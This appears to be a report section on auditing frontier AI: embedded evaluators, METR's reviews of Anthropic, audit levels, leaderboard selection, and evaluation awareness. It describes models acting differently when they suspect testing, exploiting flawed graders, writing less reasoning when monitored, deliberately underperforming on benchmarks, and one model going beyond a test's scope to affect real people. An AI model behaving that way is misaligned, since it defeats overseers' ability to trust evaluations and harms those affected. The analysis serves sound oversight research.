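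GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every three months. Transluce and OpenAI's six-week pilot falls well short of that, though they intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluators will achieve little if their findings do not affect the company's decisions, a problem that wider access alone would not fix.

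OpenAI's treatment of its own staff may also limit what assessors hear. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Some accounts identify the organisation as METR, but Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), a summary of the press coverage, does not name it. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the three had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face attack.

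The researchers denied misconduct in an open letter on 8 October and warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI said that it had investigated, that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust", and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. It is unclear from the public statements who is right. Either way, engineers who saw this happen may hesitate to volunteer information to an assessor, particularly if they aren't on the approved list. The PIP employees who knew about the unapproved gel never told the auditors.

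### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's reviews show that an outside evaluator can criticise a company's reasoning in detail, even when the company may redact the result. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this claim.

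Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the questions too coarse, and their framing unsuitable. METR's earlier research had also found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. If a company asks 15 researchers whether a model could replace them and all say no, the true share who would say yes could still be as high as 18% at 95% confidence. With so few answers, one mistake matters, and METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no".

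METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument, which concentrated on whether the model could fully automate research. A model that only made human researchers much faster might also be dangerous. METR recommended a larger survey with more detailed answers, along with other evidence that could give earlier warning.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests. A pass or fail result would have hidden that METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but found the argument for it bad. This matters because Anthropic could repeat the argument for its next model even if the conclusion were no longer true.

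The review relied partly on confidential material. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, some of this material came from METR's earlier review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model. For that earlier review, Anthropic had given METR a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and a version of the sabotage report containing five passages that the public version omits. METR published one review of the original February report and another that accounted for Anthropic's planned corrections, so readers can see what the company changed after the criticism.

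In October METR reviewed a later report in which Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from its models acting against their developers' intentions to be low. 春夏冬 reports that METR agreed but attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards. METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. Confidential examples of past misbehaviour had also convinced METR that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public report suggested. Anthropic had the right to block the review or redact any part of it, but did neither.

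The next assessment was much harder for readers to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was able to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. One composite of benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

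Anthropic said in its public August report that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". In the confidential version, it put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic's public statement was defensible but more reassuring than the confidential figures, and only someone with access to both versions could have noticed the difference.

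METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The assessment does not test Anthropic's October terms, which limit redactions to set categories, because it was done under terms that let the company redact any non-public information. Even so, readers gain little from a company giving up its veto if it can still remove most of the evidence.

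### A scale for audits

In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a way to describe how much an audit can establish. Their paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, defines such an audit as one in which outsiders use confidential information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security and compare its practices with relevant standards. They rank audits on four AI Assurance Levels:

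- **AAL-1** is a time-limited audit of particular systems, much like the better outside evaluations that companies already arrange.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors deeper access, so they depend less on what the company chooses to show them.
- **AAL-3** goes further in the same direction and provides correspondingly more confidence.
- **AAL-4** is continuous verification designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors. It might be reliable enough to support a treaty.

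Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The highest levels depend partly on technical methods that researchers have not yet developed.

The levels measure how thorough an audit is, like the evaluation assurance levels in Common Criteria, so even a dangerous model could receive an AAL-4 audit. An AAL-1 auditor at PIP might have found the paperwork in order, while an AAL-4 auditor would have compared the gel purchases with the number of implants. Transluce's pilot looks closest to AAL-1. METR's position at Anthropic is probably nearer to AAL-2, though an evaluator whose access depends on the company's consent would have difficulty exposing determined deception.

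The paper also recommends accrediting auditors, creating a body to oversee them, and exploring alternatives to payment by the audited company. Accreditation would help buyers and regulators identify competent auditors. Voting machines had a standard to test against, so NIST's assessors could fault SysTest for not validating its test methods. But AI evaluators have far fewer settled methods, and an accreditor that demanded them too early might exclude the people inventing better ones.

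An overseer could re-examine a sample of audits, as the US accounting oversight board does with audits of company accounts. It would need the same confidential evidence as the original auditors. Without it, the overseer would have to trust the auditors on most of what mattered, as METR's readers had to trust METR in November.

Anthropic agrees that funding for evaluations should eventually come from governments or a fund with several contributors. Neither source exists yet, so Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluation work. The two companies each expect to spend at least $1 billion in this area over five years. This creates the usual conflict of interest, because Accenture's large investment depends partly on a good relationship with Anthropic.

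### Private auditors, governments or a neutral assigner

Brundage and colleagues favour independent auditors who are themselves supervised. This could quickly make use of existing expertise, and METR's May review shows that such an organisation can contradict the company that gave it access. But Europe's notified bodies also work under public supervision, and journalists still found some willing to approve a dangerous hip replacement. Supervision can remove a bad auditor without changing the incentives of the others.

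Refusing fees, as Transluce has done, removes only part of the problem. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify some of these staff. The published reviews give little sign that METR has been lenient, but friendships could affect which questions it asks in ways readers would not see.

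Jobs and takeovers create similar ties. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before choosing it as an assessor, but Goodfire refused. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but Mowshowitz sees its work as closer to contracting than to independent assessment, because the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Merlin Stein and colleagues compared audits in nine other regimes and argued for a larger government role. They recommended that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Such tests involve sensitive information and are expensive to verify. Private auditors under public oversight could handle company governance, security, and tests that only require asking a model questions. They estimated that a large jurisdiction might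 need hundreds of staff.

Government evaluators don't need to please a client, and a law could give them access that a company cannot withdraw. But the US programme for encryption modules has had long queues and few reviewers, and a government would have to compete with AI companies for specialists. A change of president can also quickly put a certifier out of favour, as happened to UL with the Cyber Trust Mark. A government that wants its own companies to lead the world, or uses their models in its work, also has a reason to avoid bad news about those models.

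Another proposal is to let a neutral party choose the auditor. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues discussed it in *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a study of audits in fields such as finance and environmental regulation. The Gujarat experiment supports the idea, since auditors there reported far more truthfully when factories no longer chose and paid them. Under this proposal, OpenAI could no longer pick its assessors or approve their staff.

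Random assignment works best when many auditors can do the same job. Frontier AI has only a few, and their skills differ. SecureBio, for example, would be a poor choice to assess monitoring software. METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a lottery might keep picking it. A neutral assigner could still rotate people within each specialty and set the scope of the work. It could also hold the money for evaluations, which would make it safer for an evaluator to offend a company.

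These proposals can be combined. A government could guarantee access and collect a levy, an independent body could use the levy to appoint private specialists, and public employees could handle the tests that involve state secrets. The independent body would still need protection from ministers and from the companies. Appointing its members for long fixed terms would help protect it from ministers, but some of the people best qualified to serve will have worked for the companies.

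### Differences from product laboratories

A laboratory that distrusts a manufacturer can often buy the product as an ordinary customer. Nobody can buy an unreleased model, a training run or the records of an internal monitoring system, so an AI evaluator must ask the company for access to them. Better rules on how evaluators are paid would not solve this, because an evaluator that accepts no money can still lose its access.

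AI companies also have less need to search for a lenient evaluator than device makers, which must find a notified body willing to give them an easy assessment. An AI company can invite the strictest evaluator and limit what it may examine. METR could do excellent work on OpenAI's largest training run and never see a problem in a smaller one. A list of the requests a company refused may therefore be as informative as the findings, and Transluce has promised to publish one.

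A second team could repeat Gujarat's pollution measurements within weeks, but repeating METR's November assessment would require another group with access to the same confidential records. Even if a test is well run, the developer may soon alter the model. Anthropic hopes eventually to have several evaluators with employee-like access, each publishing its own analysis. Outsiders could use their disagreements to help judge reliability, provided the evaluators did not settle them privately first.

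Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits their daily work, but a bank cannot send its examiners away, and the examiners can call on a regulator with legal powers. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

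## Frontier models that change after testing or recognise the test

Outside evaluators usually test a frontier model shortly before its release, and people may later use a different version. Companies can also test many versions privately and publish only the best score, as some did on a popular leaderboard in 2025. Recent models often recognise tests, so even an unchanged model might behave differently in ordinary use. It is uncertain how much this distorts the results. OpenAI compared six models and found that they did worse in safety tests than in real use.

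### What can change between a test and use

A model's name usually refers to a whole service, which includes instructions, tools and filters as well as the model's parameters. The developer can change each of these separately.

| What changes | Why an earlier result may no longer hold |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint (a saved state of the model during training) | Evaluators often receive a checkpoint from weeks before release, and the developer keeps training |
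| Further training after release | A new round of training can alter how the model behaves, sometimes under the same name |
| System prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation) | A few new sentences can affect the answers that every user gets |
| Tools | A model that could only write text may gain web search or the ability to run programs |
| Safeguards | The developer may loosen or tighten the filters that block dangerous requests |
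| Reasoning effort | A model that works longer on each problem may solve harder ones, including dangerous ones |
| Compression | Storing the parameters less precisely makes a model cheaper to run but can cause more mistakes |

METR (2026) tested an early checkpoint of Claude Mythos 5.2, which it calls "Model 3 Early". It recorded its observations on 23 September and published them on 9 November. It now refers readers to a later assessment based on much more internal information. In 2025 Apollo Research also tested an early version of a model, Claude Opus 4, and advised Anthropic not to release it because it was too ready to deceive people. Anthropic trained the model further and judged the released version much better behaved, so Apollo Research's result would have been a poor guide to that version.

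Sometimes the product changes during the evaluation. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI corrected many of them while testing continued. That is a good use of testing, but the early results describe safeguards that no longer exist.

A developer can also release one model to different customers with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that they are the same model. Fable is for the public, while Mythos is for approved users and has looser restrictions in biology and cybersecurity. A test of one therefore doesn't establish how safe the other is.

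Evaluators may have good reasons to test under unusual conditions. When AISI tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, it left the model's internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Those runs provide a lot of evidence about what the model may do without safeguards, but they do not show how often Fable 5, the version Anthropic released to the public with safeguards on, would do the same.

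A developer can change a model after release without renaming it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, but withdrew the update within days because it had made the model too flattering.

### Detecting changes from outside

Officials can check a voting machine by comparing the hashes of its files with those of the certified files. Outsiders can do this for an AI model only if the developer has published its parameters. With a closed model they see only its answers, so they send the same questions at intervals and look for differences.

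Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). Accuracy at identifying whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%. The researchers traced part of the fall to the June version being less likely to work step by step when asked. A lower score can therefore reflect a change in how a model responds to instructions, even if its ability is the same.

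A checker also has to allow for chance, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model gets 80% of 500 questions right one month and 70% the next. The gap is nearly four times its standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. A fall to 78% would be much harder to detect, and the checker would need more than 3,000 questions for the gap to reach two standard errors. Someone who ran such a check every day and raised an alarm at the usual 5% level would get about 18 false alarms a year.

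Compressed copies are hard to detect because they are meant to give nearly the same answers as the original. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared the full range of answers instead of a score. They tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers measurably different from those produced by Meta's published parameters. Compression was one possible cause, but the test alone could not confirm it. The method also needs a trusted original, which outsiders don't have for closed models.

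Users sometimes suspect companies of serving a weaker version of a model at busy times. In September 2025, Anthropic denied doing this and blamed several weeks of complaints about Claude on three software faults. At its worst, one fault sent 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. The complaints had pointed to a problem that Anthropic's own tests missed.

### The best of 27 versions

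Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena type a question, receive answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. The operators, now a company called LMArena, turn these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from their results against one another. If models A and B have scores R_A and R_B, then

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

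A lead of 17 points means winning about 52% of votes. Small gaps still matter commercially because they determine who can claim first place.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests and found that some companies had tested many unnamed versions of a model before choosing which to release. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4, and Google had ten between January and March 2025. It found no private versions from academic laboratories. The companies did not have to publish the scores of the versions they dropped.

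Publishing only the best of several scores can make a model look better than it is, as can happen when medical models are tested repeatedly on the same patients. Suppose a company has several versions of a model, each with a true score of 1,200, and the scores estimated from votes have a standard error of 10 points. If the company publishes only the highest estimate, it will probably be above 1,200.

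| Versions tested | Average published score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 1,208 |
| 10 | 1,215 |
| 27 | 1,220 |

A competitor that entered a single model with a true score of 1,210 would probably rank below the highest-scoring of the 27, even though its model was better.

The researchers tested this on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of a model under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The researchers' estimates of the effect with more versions are less reliable. The paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place, and about 50 points from twenty versions in another.

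LMArena pointed out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, so the difference in their scores was ordinary noise. This is correct but does not answer the objection, because a company that can pick the higher score benefits from noise. LMArena also said that any developer could submit as many private versions as the site had room for, and that large companies submitted more because they built more.

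LMArena had first replied that it published only the score of the model a company released. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that this reply skipped over the paper's point about selection. He noted that the paper also criticised the site for giving some companies' models far more contests than others. LMArena's reply would be stronger if the published score used only votes cast after the company had chosen which model to release, because new votes would then gradually remove the effect of luck.

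Some of the gain from choosing among versions is real, because one version may suit voters better than the others. LMArena told The Decoder that it was "a positive thing" if testing helped models meet the preferences of millions of people. That is reasonable if the aim is a pleasant chatbot, but a model can learn to please this audience without becoming much better at anything else. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a similar test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, but their finding that identical copies of a model got different scores can be accepted without trusting their motives.

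In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena, and users wondered why it seemed worse than models ranked below it. The press article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* gives a likely reason. Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that users could not get. The version Meta released placed 32nd when LMArena added it. Qihoo had similarly sent laboratories antivirus software that few customers had.

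LMArena promised clearer rules after that episode, and its published policy limits the public leaderboard to models that are generally available. This makes it harder to rank one version and release another, but it doesn't limit how many versions a company may try first. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit, such as three at a time, and for permanent publication of every score. Publishing the scores would help more than a limit, because readers could then correct for the number of attempts.

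### Why testing the final version may come too late

OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face in 2026. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the finished model could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

The timing supports Apollo Research's claim that a model can do harm before release, but it doesn't show that an embedded evaluator would have prevented the attack. OpenAI's own employees did not stop it in time. An outsider might have asked questions that the employees were too busy to ask, but that is a guess.

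Apollo Research gives two further reasons for starting earlier. Many risks depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which an evaluator cannot learn from the model alone. Tests of the final version may also miss something that was visible during training. Suppose that halfway through training a model begins to reason openly about deceiving its developer. The developer notices and trains it on better examples until the reasoning disappears. This may have removed the tendency to deceive or only the open reasoning about it, and the final version could pass the same tests in either case.

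Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) gives two conditions that must both hold for this to defeat a final test. The model would have to avoid obvious misbehaviour while people could catch it, and its reasoning would have to be too obscure for evaluators to predict what it would do elsewhere. Apollo Research is "very uncertain" whether such models are easier to catch during training, but considers it likely. Its joint work with OpenAI offers some support. Apollo Research reports that, as reinforcement learning continued, models could increasingly favour what the grader preferred over what users had asked for. Evaluators can see such a trend only by comparing several checkpoints.

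The proposed assessments have three levels:

- **Checkpoint tests:** evaluators run the same tests on several saved versions from the training run.
- **Data inspections:** evaluators examine what the model learned from and which behaviour earned rewards.
- **Process reviews:** the developer records each problem it noticed during training and what it did in response, and evaluators read the record.

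Data inspections are the most sensitive level, because training data and methods are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. Apollo Research suggests beginning with old training runs or small extracts. Inspectors can work while training continues, so the inspections need not delay a release the way a long test of the final version does.

OpenAI has begun to allow some of this in a pilot with Apollo Research that covers training, evaluations and internal use. The six evaluators will ask whether training rewards attempts to subvert OpenAI's controls, whether tests can provoke such attempts, whether any occur in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind them. These questions closely match the four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence, according to Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026).

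Embedded evaluators face limits even with good access. Apollo Research said in July that nobody had yet seen a model develop stable hidden goals outside an experiment, so evaluators do not know which signs in training would predict it. They also don't know how much correction is too much, because a series of individually sensible fixes may together teach the model to look good. An evaluator who leaves at release cannot see the tools and instructions that customers add later.

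### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, under test. Researchers look for signs of it in the model's written reasoning or, using interpretability tools, in its internal activity. In a talk summarised as *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Apollo Research's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, gave rates of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models after reinforcement learning.

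Later figures are higher. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Singapore laboratory Neo Research gave the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 a score of 60%. In 96% of runs in AISI's pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reported that figure from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI has found that its agents write down noticeably less of their reasoning when they learn they are being monitored.

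Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 uses a stricter measure. One model, equipped with interpretability tools, examines each transcript from an automated audit, and another grades the findings from 1 to 10. A grade of 6 or more means that awareness of being tested appeared to influence a definite choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, all earlier models.

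These numbers count different things, so they do not form a single trend. AISI's 96% includes runs in which the model only raised the possibility, whereas Anthropic's 43% counts only cases with some link to what the model did. The four Anthropic figures are the most comparable, and they rise only moderately. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude more broadly that many properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected.

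### What a high rate says about behaviour in use

If a model often recognises that it is being tested, a good test result is weaker evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing. This doesn't show that the model behaves badly at those times, just as a driver who notices a speed camera may already have been keeping to the limit.

Suppose a model behaves well in all of 500 test runs but suspects it is being tested in 480 of them. If suspicion affects its behaviour, only the other 20 runs resemble ordinary use. At 95% confidence, 20 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 14%, whereas 500 would lower that limit to 0.6%. The 20 runs may also be unrepresentative, because they probably came from the scenarios that looked least like tests.

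A better approach is to change the model's awareness of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. Hobbhahn reported that covert misbehaviour rose when this awareness was removed and fell when it was added. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice gave models a programming task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

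Fable 5.2 also cheated far less than other models across peralice's wider benchmark, but when an ordinary programming task had a flawed grader, it exploited the flaws. peralice's impression was that it exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did, so the benchmark probably made it look more honest than it was. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

In contrast, OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that all six models tested made the right decision less often in evaluations than in comparable real use. The study examined how agents on long tasks responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured improved its results substantially, and naming the wrong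 purpose made them substantially worse. The largest gaps occurred in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

The two findings may be compatible, because peralice's added sentence both announced a test and hinted that it was about behaviour. If the perceived purpose of a test matters most, evaluators should record whether a model suspects it is being tested and what it thinks the test measures. OpenAI's result is also a reason not to assume that models always behave better in tests than in real use. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may ignore a warning that it would heed in real use.

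Without such experiments, it is hard to explain an improvement. After the incident in AISI's hacking test, newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether to credit better training or awareness of the test. cheema similarly complains that the Mythos 5.2 system card offers little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour. Readers need that estimate more than the 43%. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

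More realistic tests would help, but Chen, Ghersengorin and Conitzer (2025) argue that evaluators should also allow for models that understand their situation and reason strategically about it. They propose using game theory to check whether a test's conclusions would still hold for such models. Apollo Research (2026) wants outside evaluators to have deeper access, including to a model's internal workings, so that they depend less on how it chooses to act. IAPS's policy brief *Evaluation Awareness* warns that outside evaluators currently lack the time and access for rigorous tests. It also urges policymakers to keep models' reasoning readable, since much of the evidence comes from reading it.

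### Results that lapse, and reviews after a change

Test reports on AI models rarely say when readers should stop relying on their findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) suggests that each finding list the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. For example, a finding about a model without web search would lapse on the day the developer added web search.

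Expiry triggered by a change is more precise than the fixed end dates on encryption certificates, which can expire even if the software has not changed. But someone has to notice the change, and often only the developer can. Evaluators do not yet routinely use automatic expiry. METR's note sending readers to its later assessment is a partial, manual substitute.

Reviews triggered by events are more common. Anthropic's system cards for Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 include findings from METR, so a new release already prompts some outside testing. AISI has described a longer list of triggers, including new tools, training for a specialised field, and the ability to handle longer inputs. The list also includes outside developments, such as new software that helps users get more out of an existing model, which can make the model more dangerous without its developer changing anything.

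Brundage and colleagues propose reserving thorough reviews for things that change slowly, such as a company's management, and using automatic checks for things that can change overnight. Developers already run some continuous checks. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring during training and internal use alongside fixed tests, and OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and real use. Outsiders can repeat fixed sets of questions, but they cannot see most of what OpenAI monitors.

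The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has the most detailed rule on when a new model can do without a new outside evaluation. The code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused. For each serious risk, companies that sign it must have qualified outsiders evaluate a model unless they cannot find any or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A model meets that description if:

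1. the company foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm;
2. its scores on quick, up-to-date benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, apart from small increases that do not materially raise the risk;
3. the company knows of no difference in the model, its tools or its safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

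A lower score is safer under the second condition because the benchmarks measure dangerous abilities. A company that compressed its model to save money could probably meet all three conditions if its safeguards still worked on the compressed copy.

The reference model must normally have been through a full risk assessment. This limits bio-creep, because a company can't use one exempt model to justify the next, slightly riskier one. But models already on the market when the code appeared can also serve as references, and some of them had less thorough assessments. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or carry out the full process, so the exemption can lapse, much as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

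As with minor updates to medical devices, the company decides whether the exemption applies. The EU's AI Office can question that decision, but outsiders may never learn of it, because the code does not require a company to publish even a summary of its safety report on an exempt model. The benchmarks are also vulnerable to evaluation awareness, since a model that recognised the test and did badly on purpose would look safer.
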